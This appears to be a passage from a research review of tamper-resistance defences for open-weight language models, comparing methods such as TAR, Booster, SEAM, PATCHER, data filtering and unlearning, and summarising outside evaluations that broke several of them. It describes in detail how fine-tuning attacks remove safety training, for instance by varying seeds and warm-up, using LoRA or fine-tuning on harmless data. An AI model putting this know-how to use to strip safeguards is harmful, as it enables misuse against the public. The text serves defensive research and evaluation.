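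Even when training measured the harmful loss after a simulated attack, maximising that loss mostly raised its starting value, which is all the ordinary adversarial loss does. It is less clear why maximising entropy worked better. High cross-entropy at every step of an attack would have served the defender equally well, so the difference lies in what training achieved, not in the goal. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the cross-entropy version capped it.

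The evidence is smoothed loss curves from TAR's own training, where the only attacker was the simulated one. The closest test with real attacks is the adapted version of MLAC, which also maximised a capped cross-entropy. It did badly on biology but left accuracy at 32.3% on chemistry and 30.9% on cybersecurity, not far above TAR's 27.6% and 29.5%. It also lost much more general knowledge than TAR, and its training diverged without the cap.

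Maximising entropy does not help much without the simulated attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised entropy on hazardous text only at the released weights, the attacks raised accuracy on the biology questions from 33.2% to 60.1%.

### Booster's single step

Booster (2025) reduces the inner loop to one step. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, the defence penalises the amount by which one harmful training step lowers the harmful loss. Let g be the gradient of the harmful loss L_h, and let the simulated step have a fixed length s. The penalty is:

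L_h(θ) − L_h(θ − s · g/‖g‖) ≈ s · ‖g‖

To a first approximation, Booster penalises the size of the harmful gradient. If the gradient has length 2 and the step has length 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.2. If training shortens the gradient to 0.5, the same step lowers the loss by only about 0.05.

Booster's aim is almost the opposite of that in *Representation Noising*, which treats steep gradients as an obstacle to the attacker. Booster also doesn't need the harmful loss to be high. A model that gives "First" a probability of 0.01 can satisfy Booster if small changes to the weights hardly affect that probability. Suppressing the token further doesn't help, because the gradient on the token's score is already close to its maximum.

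The penalty applies only to the slope of the harmful loss at the attacker's starting weights, so the loss may fall steeply a little further away. An attacker can cross a small flat region by training for longer or with a higher learning rate.

### Models that break when attacked

Other defences aim for self-destruction. The defender lets harmful fine-tuning lower the harmful loss but tries to make it ruin the model's general abilities too, so that the attacker gets a compliant but useless model.

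CTRAP (2026) uses a one-step look-ahead. It simulates a harmful training step, then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. The released model behaves normally, but harmful training should push it towards printing that token whatever the user asks.

SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, propose, simulates no attack. It instead works on two gradients at the current weights: g_harm, from harmful answers, and g_benign, from ordinary instructions. In the notation used for the adversarial loss, the objective is:

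L_SEAM = ℓ_stability − β · ln ℓ_ascent + γ · cos(g_harm, g_benign)

The first two terms are the adversarial loss with a logarithm, and SEAM applies the ascent term at every layer, as RepNoise does. The last term is new. Minimising it turns the two gradients against each other. Wang and colleagues set β to 1 and γ to 0.01. (Their paper uses β for the second of these.)

To a first approximation, one attack step with learning rate η changes the loss on ordinary instructions by:

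−η · ‖g_harm‖ · ‖g_benign‖ · cos(g_harm, g_benign)

When the cosine is negative, this change is positive, so every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary ones. For example, with gradient lengths of 2 and 1, a cosine of −0.5 and η = 0.01, each step adds 0.01 to the ordinary loss. Optimising the cosine requires second derivatives, which SEAM estimates by moving the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change.

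Wang and colleagues removed each term of the loss in turn. Without the cosine term, attacks left the model's general abilities mostly intact, so that term causes the self-destruction. Without the ascent term, which is the adversarial loss, the damage was smaller. They explain that ascent lengthens the attack, which gives the cosine term more steps in which to cause damage. This explanation fits the evidence that ascent delays an attack rather than stopping it.

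SEAM's reported results are strong. On Llama-2-7b, the defence lowered the average score on four general benchmarks only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before. In one test, the defender used half of the harm categories in BeaverTails and the attacker used the other half.

| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, no defence | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
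|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 5.0% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 27.1% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.5% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.2% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 77.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

At high learning rates, the attacked model lost much of its general ability and scored zero for harmfulness. The attack at the lowest rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, is the most worrying. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%, and by that rule this attack narrowly succeeded. The default attack lasted only 250 steps, so an obvious next test would be a much longer attack at the lowest rate.

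An attacker could also train on harmless data at the same time, to repair the general abilities that the harmful data damages. Wang and colleagues mixed BeaverTails pairs into ordinary instructions. With 20% harmful data, the undefended model reached a harmfulness of 76.6%, while the SEAM model stayed at 9.5% and kept its general ability. They also report that SEAM withstood attacks with an added loss on harmless tasks, but they leave to future work attacks designed specifically to get around self-destruction.

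Even if a self-destructing model works perfectly, the attacker loses only the computing time spent on the broken copy. They still have the original file and can start again with different settings.

### Small changes that overturned the results

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues published the main outside test of TAR and RepNoise, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They attacked the models released by the teams behind the two defences. They mostly used the kinds of attack that those teams had claimed their defences could resist, and changed small details.

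| Change | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five random seeds | TAR | In each of three attacks, the best run passed 60% on hazardous biology. The original paper reported about 45% for one attack and no recovery for the other two. |
| Shuffled data, five seeds | RepNoise | At the two higher learning rates, the worst run was about as harmful as the undefended model. |
| A standard training program | Both | The attacks succeeded more consistently. |
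| 100 warm-up steps, then a falling learning rate | TAR | An unreliable attack became a consistently successful one. |
| Chat formatting, with the whole answer read | TAR, first version | Accuracy *before any attack* rose from about 25% to over 45%. |

The original RepNoise code did not shuffle the attacker's data, so every run of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues could reproduce the published scores, but each was a single draw from a wide range of possible results. An attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best model, so the defender's worst case matters more than the average over seeds.

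The warm-up result helps explain how TAR works. During warm-up, the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. When warm-up was too short, Qi and colleagues saw very large gradients in the first few steps of an attack on TAR, followed by a spike in the loss. They suspect that the resulting large updates broke the model. With 100 warm-up steps instead of 30, and a learning rate that fell afterwards, most of the spike disappeared and the loss declined smoothly towards zero.

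In one attack on TAR, the loss never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues offered this long plateau as evidence that TAR generalises far beyond its 64 simulated steps. If Qi and colleagues are right, such a plateau may only show that the attack damaged the model at the start. Spectral deformation also makes training unstable, but deliberately and for any usable learning rate, whereas a routine training setting was enough to avoid the instability with TAR.

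Neither defence seems to have removed the information it targeted, and an attacker may not need any harmful data to undo them. Fine-tuning TAR on its own retain set, which should contain nothing about biological weapons, largely restored its accuracy on the hazardous questions. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on a hundred harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions.

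Qi and colleagues also found damage that the original TAR evaluation had missed. In the newer of TAR's two published versions, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 54.7% to 21.1% on the programming test HumanEval. The older version had revealed hazardous knowledge when prompts used chat formatting, because its retain set contained a lot of biology. Removing the biology texts fixed this, but the newer model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

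Finally, they criticise the TAR paper for averaging over its 28 attacks, as if an attacker would pick a method at random. Twenty of the attacks were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset, and only two were the LoRA attacks that broke the defence.

### Four templates and 72 attacks

Qi and colleagues tested two defences and mostly varied the details of the attack. In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens to a wider range of defences when the attacker just keeps training. They first reviewed fifteen defences and reduced their objectives to four templates.

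| Template | What training protects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Safe behaviour under small changes to weights or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA |
| Information removal | Harmful representations as they are during training | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | The model after a simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling | A link between harmful progress and loss of general ability | SEAM, SDD |

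The second template's formula contains an ascent term, so without its extra removal term it is essentially the adversarial loss. KT-IPA combines the second and third templates. SDD trains the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that undoing this behaviour will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four templates share a weakness. Each represents the attacker in a limited way, such as by a small disturbance or a short simulated attack, and nothing maintains the protection after release. They conclude that enough training will move the model beyond the region that the defender prepared. This is plausible but unproven, since a defence could hold outside the region it trained on, and their experiments test whether it does.

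The six defences were Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD, and the four models were Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. Each attack used LoRA and lasted 3,375 steps. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, and the StrongREJECT score rose by an average of 0.372.

Counting increases in harmfulness is a weak test, since the smallest was only 0.022. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, every defended model finished within 0.013 of the undefended one, so the defences made almost no difference. In most runs on all four models, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defences did not delay the rise for long.

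Harmful training did not reliably ruin the self-destructing models either. With CTRAP on Zephyr at the highest rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while accuracy on general questions fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%. With Vaccine on Llama-2, the attack raised harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393 and also raised general accuracy from 45.1% to 53.7%.

The clear exception was VAA on Zephyr. VAA disturbs the weights during safety training and emphasises the examples on which the model does worst. Harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defence had cut general accuracy from 66.4% to 42.5% before the attack, so part of the low score may reflect a weaker model. VAA was less effective elsewhere. On Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and general accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%.

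Each run used a single random seed, which is a weakness because seeds mattered so much for RepNoise and TAR. All the attacks used the same dataset, and the general-ability score came from 600 questions that also helped select the settings for some of the defences. The experiments left out TAR, SEAM and every defence in the information-removal template. Still, the same pattern appeared across four models and three templates, which is hard to attribute to chance.

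This study reports harmfulness at many points during an attack, which is more useful than reporting only a final score. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing open-weight models, does the same and summarises the whole run in one number, the tamper resistance integral.

### Longer simulated attacks

If look-ahead defences fail because their simulated attacks are too short, defenders could simulate longer ones, but this would take much more compute. TAR runs a new 64-step attack for every outer update, or 48,000 attack steps over its training. With 1,000-step attacks, the total would be 750,000.

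*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a cheaper method called PATCHER. It runs one long attack on the current weights and records the total change, δ = θ′ − θ. It then reuses this "attack vector" for many defence updates, each of which minimises:

α · L(θ + δ; safe answers) + (1 − α) · L(θ; safe answers)

The first term of the loss trains the model to give safe answers even with the attack added to its weights, and the second keeps the released model safe. If the program reuses a 1,000-step attack for 50 updates, it runs an average of 20 attack steps per update.

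The paper supports this with a bound on how wrong the defender's gradient can be, relative to the gradient for the real attack. For a small learning rate η, the error is at most about:

η · [M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train)]

T_test and T_train are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks. M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the losses on harmful and safe answers, and G limits how large the harmful gradient can be compared with the safe one. Lengthening the simulated attack shrinks the second part, which disappears when the two attacks are equally long. Reusing the attack vector adds an error proportional to η², which is small if the defender does not reuse the vector for too long.

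Simulating a longer attack does not remove the first part of the bound. This part comes from the first-order approximation, which ignores how the attack itself undoes a change in the starting weights, and it grows with the length of the real attack. The theory therefore supports simulating longer attacks, but it does not guarantee protection against an attacker who can train indefinitely.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and full fine-tuning, in which the attacker changes every weight. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the attack, on three sets of test questions.

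| Attacker's data | Defence | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| BeaverTails | PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |
| Toxic-DPO | Ordinary safety training | 76.1% | 25.2% | 71.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | PATCHER | 71.4% | 15.7% | 57.3% |

PATCHER cut the success rate of the BeaverTails attack by more than half on every test, which is real progress on a kind of attack that earlier defences handled badly. It did much better than Booster, which was no better than ordinary safety training against this attack, and TAR, which was far worse.

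The reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% in the paper's abstract match only the results for the BeaverTails attack. When the attacker used Toxic-DPO, a different collection of harmful conversations, the success rate on AdvBench fell by less than five percentage points. RepNoise was similarly weak against harmful text from a new source. The paper reports that PATCHER also works on models of other sizes, but a developer would still want outside testers to test it with data and settings they choose themselves.

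### Which defences hold best

TamperBench gives the broadest comparison. Hossain and colleagues built it to test many defences under the same conditions. They tested models that other teams had published, and also applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They attacked these models with the same search over settings.

TAR did slightly better than the other defences. It lowered the average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but had no effect on the other two models. The version that TAR's developers published lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but with the large loss of general knowledge described earlier. On the two instruction-following models, Booster, SDD and two other defences left scores within 0.04 of the undefended model's. T-Vaccine and another method, CTRL, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro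 scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, but the attacked models were still very harmful.

Poor settings could explain some of these failures, so Hossain and colleagues also tuned Booster and a version of TAR. They tuned against a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Against that attack, tuned Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, every tuned model scored at least 0.82.

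These results don't rule out a better defence. TamperBench's experiments did not include SEAM or PATCHER, the two methods whose developers reported the most promising results. But the developers of TAR and RepNoise also reported promising results, which did not hold up when other researchers tested those methods.

### What raising the attacker's cost is worth

Defenders can reply that tamper resistance doesn't have to be permanent to be useful. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around it, and present it as one way to make misuse harder to begin. Qi and colleagues point out that other security products also offer only limited protection. A safe with a TL-15 rating, for example, only has to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

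The comparison to a safe is fair, but it depends on knowing how long the defence lasts. TAR's claimed resistance to 5,000 fine-tuning steps did not hold when the attacker changed the seed or the warm-up. In later tests of relearning hazardous biology, attackers needed only about three to seven times as many steps against TAR as against an undefended model, and still fewer than 130 on average. A rating also has to cover the tools an attacker would use, including LoRA, which is common.

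Unlike a safe, which every burglar has to open for themselves, an open-weight model's defence only has to be removed once if the group that removes it uploads the result. The defence would therefore have to add more work than even the most capable group willing to share its model would take on.

A developer has to weigh that benefit against the harm the defence does to legitimate users. Losing nearly all of a model's ability to solve school maths problems is a large loss for a delay of a hundred steps. SEAM looks better on this measure, since its developers found little loss of general ability before an attack.

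The case for these defences is strongest when nobody is trying to remove the safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, and the person doing it has no reason to try several seeds or adjust the warm-up to defeat a defence. Hossain and colleagues found that after harmless fine-tuning, a Llama model with CRL, a defence that separates harmful from harmless representations, had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Booster also succeeded on Qwen3-8B when 2% of the data was harmful. A company whose training data contains a few harmful examples could benefit from such protection even if a determined attacker could remove it within minutes.

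## Suppressing a capability compared with never teaching it

Tests of a defence usually compare an attack on the defended model with the same attack on an undefended one. This measures how much the defence slows the attack, but not whether the capability is still in the model. A model that never had the capability makes a better comparison. If restoring the suppressed capability takes much less training than teaching it to that model, the defended model probably still had most of it.

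### The relearning yardstick

The comparison can be written as a ratio:

relearning ratio = training needed to restore the capability / training needed to teach it to a model that never had it

Fine-tuning attacks on the defended model and on a model that never learned the capability should use the same data and stop at the same level of performance. If restoring the capability takes 50 steps and teaching it takes 1,000, the ratio is 0.05 and the defence is superficial. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a version of this measure called the Anamnesis Index. A value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a much lower value suggests that information remains.

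The result depends heavily on the control model. A randomly initialised network is a poor choice because it has to learn grammar and general science before it can learn anything about viruses. Compared with it, even a model with every trace of virology removed would relearn quickly, and the defence would look superficial. A better control, which unlearning researchers call an oracle model, has the same architecture and is trained on the same text without the unwanted material.

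Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested the most that an output-based defence could achieve. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs almost matched. A randomly initialised network learned to copy the oracle in the same way.

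When the researchers fine-tuned all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle at every learning rate. The network that started from random weights learned about as slowly as the oracle. An arithmetic experiment, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, showed the same pattern. The three models had almost identical outputs before the attack, so the difference must be in their weights. The adversarial loss depends only on outputs, so it would be about the same for all three.

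### Willingness and knowledge

To give a harmful answer, a model needs both the willingness to comply and the knowledge the answer requires. Pre-training normally supplies both, so an attacker only has to remove the habit of refusing that later training added. If the answer requires specialised knowledge the model never learned, the attacker may also have to teach the model that knowledge.

Comparing a defended model with one that was never taught the capability is hard when the defence targets willingness to answer harmful requests. In the car-theft example, the control model's training data would have to exclude all information about how people break into cars, but such information appears in crime novels, news reports and locksmiths' advice. Even without it, the model could produce a plausible answer from ordinary words and general knowledge.

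O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect, in *Deep Ignorance*, that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance. This could explain some conflicting results. Removing hazardous biology from training data made their models hard to attack, but earlier studies that removed toxic text sometimes produced models that were *easier* to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues attacked variants of one of those filtered models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. Their explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence well. It also implies that success in removing biology is weak evidence that anyone can protect a model's refusals.

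### Bringing back facts the attacker never supplied

After a relearning attack, a model may answer correctly because it recovered old knowledge or because it learned from the attacker's data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish the two. They chose facts that a model could not infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and made Llama-3-8B unlearn all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. If the model could answer those, the information must have survived in its weights.

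They measured the result as:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three main methods tested, including gradient difference, which is the adversarial loss under another name. This held for every set of facts from pre-training, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Dropping the retain loss often didn't prevent recovery, so the need to preserve other abilities doesn't explain why the information remained. RepNoise also failed, since after a wider search over settings, accuracy on the held-out facts was as good as after fine-tuning the original model.

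The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much the model regained, because the questions had four options and guessing scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a model that could only guess would still have a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would then mean that the model had regained about four-fifths of its accuracy above chance.

The result was very different for facts learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random birthdays for invented people, then made it unlearn them. After unlearning with gradient difference, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above what guessing would give. They suspect that fine-tuned knowledge is superficial and therefore easier to remove. They tried only one such dataset, but the result is a reason to distrust evidence from *TOFU*, which also uses fine-tuning to teach a model about invented authors. Unlearning methods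 may look more thorough on *TOFU* than they would on knowledge from pre-training.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the information is gone, since a model could hide each fact separately. Deeb and Roger tried to create this situation by storing birthdays in the first half of the network and suppressing only some of them in the second half. Retraining still raised accuracy from 35% to 83%. So the test can detect some selective hiding, though it might miss other kinds.

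### Filtering hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data and the others on versions without text related to biological threats.

Their filter used a list of terms drawn from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in pre-training and 9.36% in a shorter final training stage. The weaker version used the classifier only in the final stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

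The filtered models scored at about chance on biology questions when they could not see the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as the post-training defences in the comparison withstood. Those defences used circuit breaking, which pushes a model's activations on harmful text away from their original directions.

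Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text shows more about what each defence had done. Although the text contained no special biology material, training on it quickly undid circuit breaking. The filtered models' scores didn't change. Such text can disrupt whatever was suppressing a piece of knowledge, but it can't supply knowledge the model never learned.

The 10,000 steps figure depends on the attack, however. When Rosati and colleagues took a model trained with the strong filter and fine-tuned it on questions from the biology benchmark itself, it passed 60% accuracy in 126 steps. This may be partly because practice questions teach a model how to take the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original benchmark, and they removed many questions that models could guess. A fast rise on a multiple-choice test is therefore weaker evidence of relearned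 biology than it seems.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence or combination of defences held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the questions with the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with access to the same search tool could read the abstract directly, so the model may add little. That argument is less convincing for a model that can combine many documents into a plan.

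### What it costs to teach the missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of the full attacks takes about ten hours on a single H200 processor and costs $50.

Good data may be harder to get than computing time. Developing the biology dataset and the related tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect a genuinely dangerous dataset to be harder to assemble, but they don't know how good the data has to be. An attacker who can reuse somebody else's dataset avoids the cost of developing one.

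Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in a case where the removed data is easy to obtain. They trained protein models, which predict sequences of amino acids instead of words, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the fine-tuning took less than half a percent of the pre-training computation. The cost rose with model size, so filtering would probably be harder to undo in a larger model. But these models would need far more protection to deter a laboratory.

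The protection from filtering also depends on how thoroughly it removes the unwanted text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. One filter dropped whole documents, and another replaced individual medical words and phrases with a marker. With the document filter, models with 1.8 billion weights had the medical ability that an unfiltered model could reach with about a thirtieth of the compute. With the token filter, the figure was less than one seven-thousandth.

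They also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes representations of unwanted text towards a random direction. To bring medical loss back to the unfiltered model's level, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model, and the model with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many. The relearning ratio for RMU is therefore about 0.67 or 0.08, depending on which filtered model is the control. If a filter misses some medical text, the control is easier to teach, which raises the ratio and makes unlearning look more thorough than it is.

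The RMU model began the attack with a much higher medical loss than any filtered model, but its loss fell steeply almost at once.

### Gradient ascent during pre-training

Gradient ascent works much better when it is part of pre-training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a training corpus and used the most medical of the removed documents for ascent. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the loss on those documents. This resembles the adversarial loss, but the model never learns medicine normally first.

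The table gives results for models with about a billion weights. The loss columns show how much higher each model's loss on correct answers to test questions was than an unfiltered model's. The last two columns show how much medical text an attacker needed to bring the loss on medical papers down to the unfiltered model's level.

| Method | Medical loss | Biology loss | Tokens needed | Relative to filtering |
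|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

RMU and DETER made the models similarly bad at medical questions, but the attacker needed about 14 times as much text against DETER. The timing and method of suppression therefore mattered more than the starting loss. A comparison of optimiser settings supports this. Glarou and Jaggi normally had the optimiser keep separate running averages of past gradients for ordinary training and gradient ascent. When they shared the averages in a model with 224 million weights, the increase in medical loss tripled, from 8.11 to 25.23, but resistance fell from 3.4 to 2.5 times that of filtering. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared in the first few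 steps of the attack.

In Glarou and Jaggi's tests on their smallest model, plain ascent also balanced resistance and general ability better than six alternatives, including maximising entropy. TAR's developers had found the opposite inside their simulated attacks. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that ordinary pre-training repairs the damage from ascent as it occurs, so the ascent objective doesn't need to specify what the model should predict instead.

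DETER's relearning ratio of about 20 also shows a problem with the measure, because a model can't contain less than no medical knowledge. Document filtering is imperfect, and ascent may have suppressed some of the medical knowledge it missed. But token filtering removes much more medical text and only doubled the amount of fine-tuning the attack needed, so leftover knowledge probably isn't the full explanation. DETER may also have arranged the weights so that medicine is slow to learn.

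This arrangement can be fragile. When Rosati and colleagues rescaled the attention weights of a filtered and an unfiltered model in opposite directions, the filtered model scored higher on new biology questions after the same attack, 54.0% against 42.7%. A high relearning ratio therefore doesn't show that a capability is gone, though a low one is good evidence that it survived. DETER's factor of 20 can't be considered secure until someone has tried this kind of attack on it.

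An attack on DETER needs only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the model's pre-training data. DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million weights to 20 times at about a billion. However, Glarou and Jaggi pre-trained each model with only one seed and did not test truly hazardous knowledge.

### Practical objections to filtering

Filtering has to happen before pre-training, so it can't fix an existing model. For a new model, running the filter takes little compute (less than 1% of the training compute for O'Brien and colleagues' classifier). Deciding what to remove is harder. Tse and colleagues count filtering among the most durable defences available, but note that researchers do not yet know which training text produces which capabilities. Casper and colleagues also list this as an open technical problem.

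A broad filter removes useful knowledge too. In DETER's comparison, document filtering alone made the model worse at biology questions, even though it was supposed to keep its biology knowledge. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed every document with two flagged terms, whatever the document's purpose. Standard benchmarks may not show everything the model lost.

A model can learn to refuse questions about a dangerous subject that was filtered out of its training data, but how well it does so depends on the filter. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions. The model whose training data had medical tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions, while the model whose data had whole documents removed struggled to distinguish medical questions from ordinary ones. A model may not need to understand a subject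 to refuse questions about it, only to recognise that the subject is unfamiliar, which is easier than judging whether a familiar subject is harmful.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labelling so much text accurately as the critical difficulty and studies an alternative called knowledge localisation. The method trains the model to store unwanted knowledge in a chosen set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. Harmful text that was not labelled as such can also affect mainly those weights. The developer still has to plan for localisation before pre-training.

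### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation can be applied to an existing model. It trains a new network, the student, to copy the output probabilities of that model, the teacher. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted capability in the teacher with GradDiff, entropy maximisation or RMU, then distilled the suppressed teacher into a randomly initialised student.

In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, the students relearned the unwanted capability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Information that survives inside the teacher but doesn't affect its outputs can't reach the student. A superficial defence is therefore useful here, because the teacher only has to behave as if the capability were gone, though it must do so consistently. In arithmetic, RMU damaged the wanted skills and left some of the unwanted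 ones, and its student was less resistant than the others.

Training a student from scratch costs about as much as pre-training. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

student's starting weights = (1 − m) × unlearned weights + m × s × random weights

The parameter m sets the fraction of the old network to discard, and s sets the strength of the noise. With m = 0 the student starts as a copy of the teacher, and with m = s = 1 it starts from random weights. Increasing m made the student more resistant, but repairing it took more training. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

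UNDO's results were weaker on a realistic model, Gemma-2-2B. Lee and colleagues used entropy maximisation or RMU to suppress hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then shrank the weights by a quarter without adding noise. UNDO made both kinds of knowledge slower to relearn, but the model lost an average of 4.88 points on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much data as pre-training. A developer with the full dataset could train for longer, but the cost would be much closer to that of building a new model.
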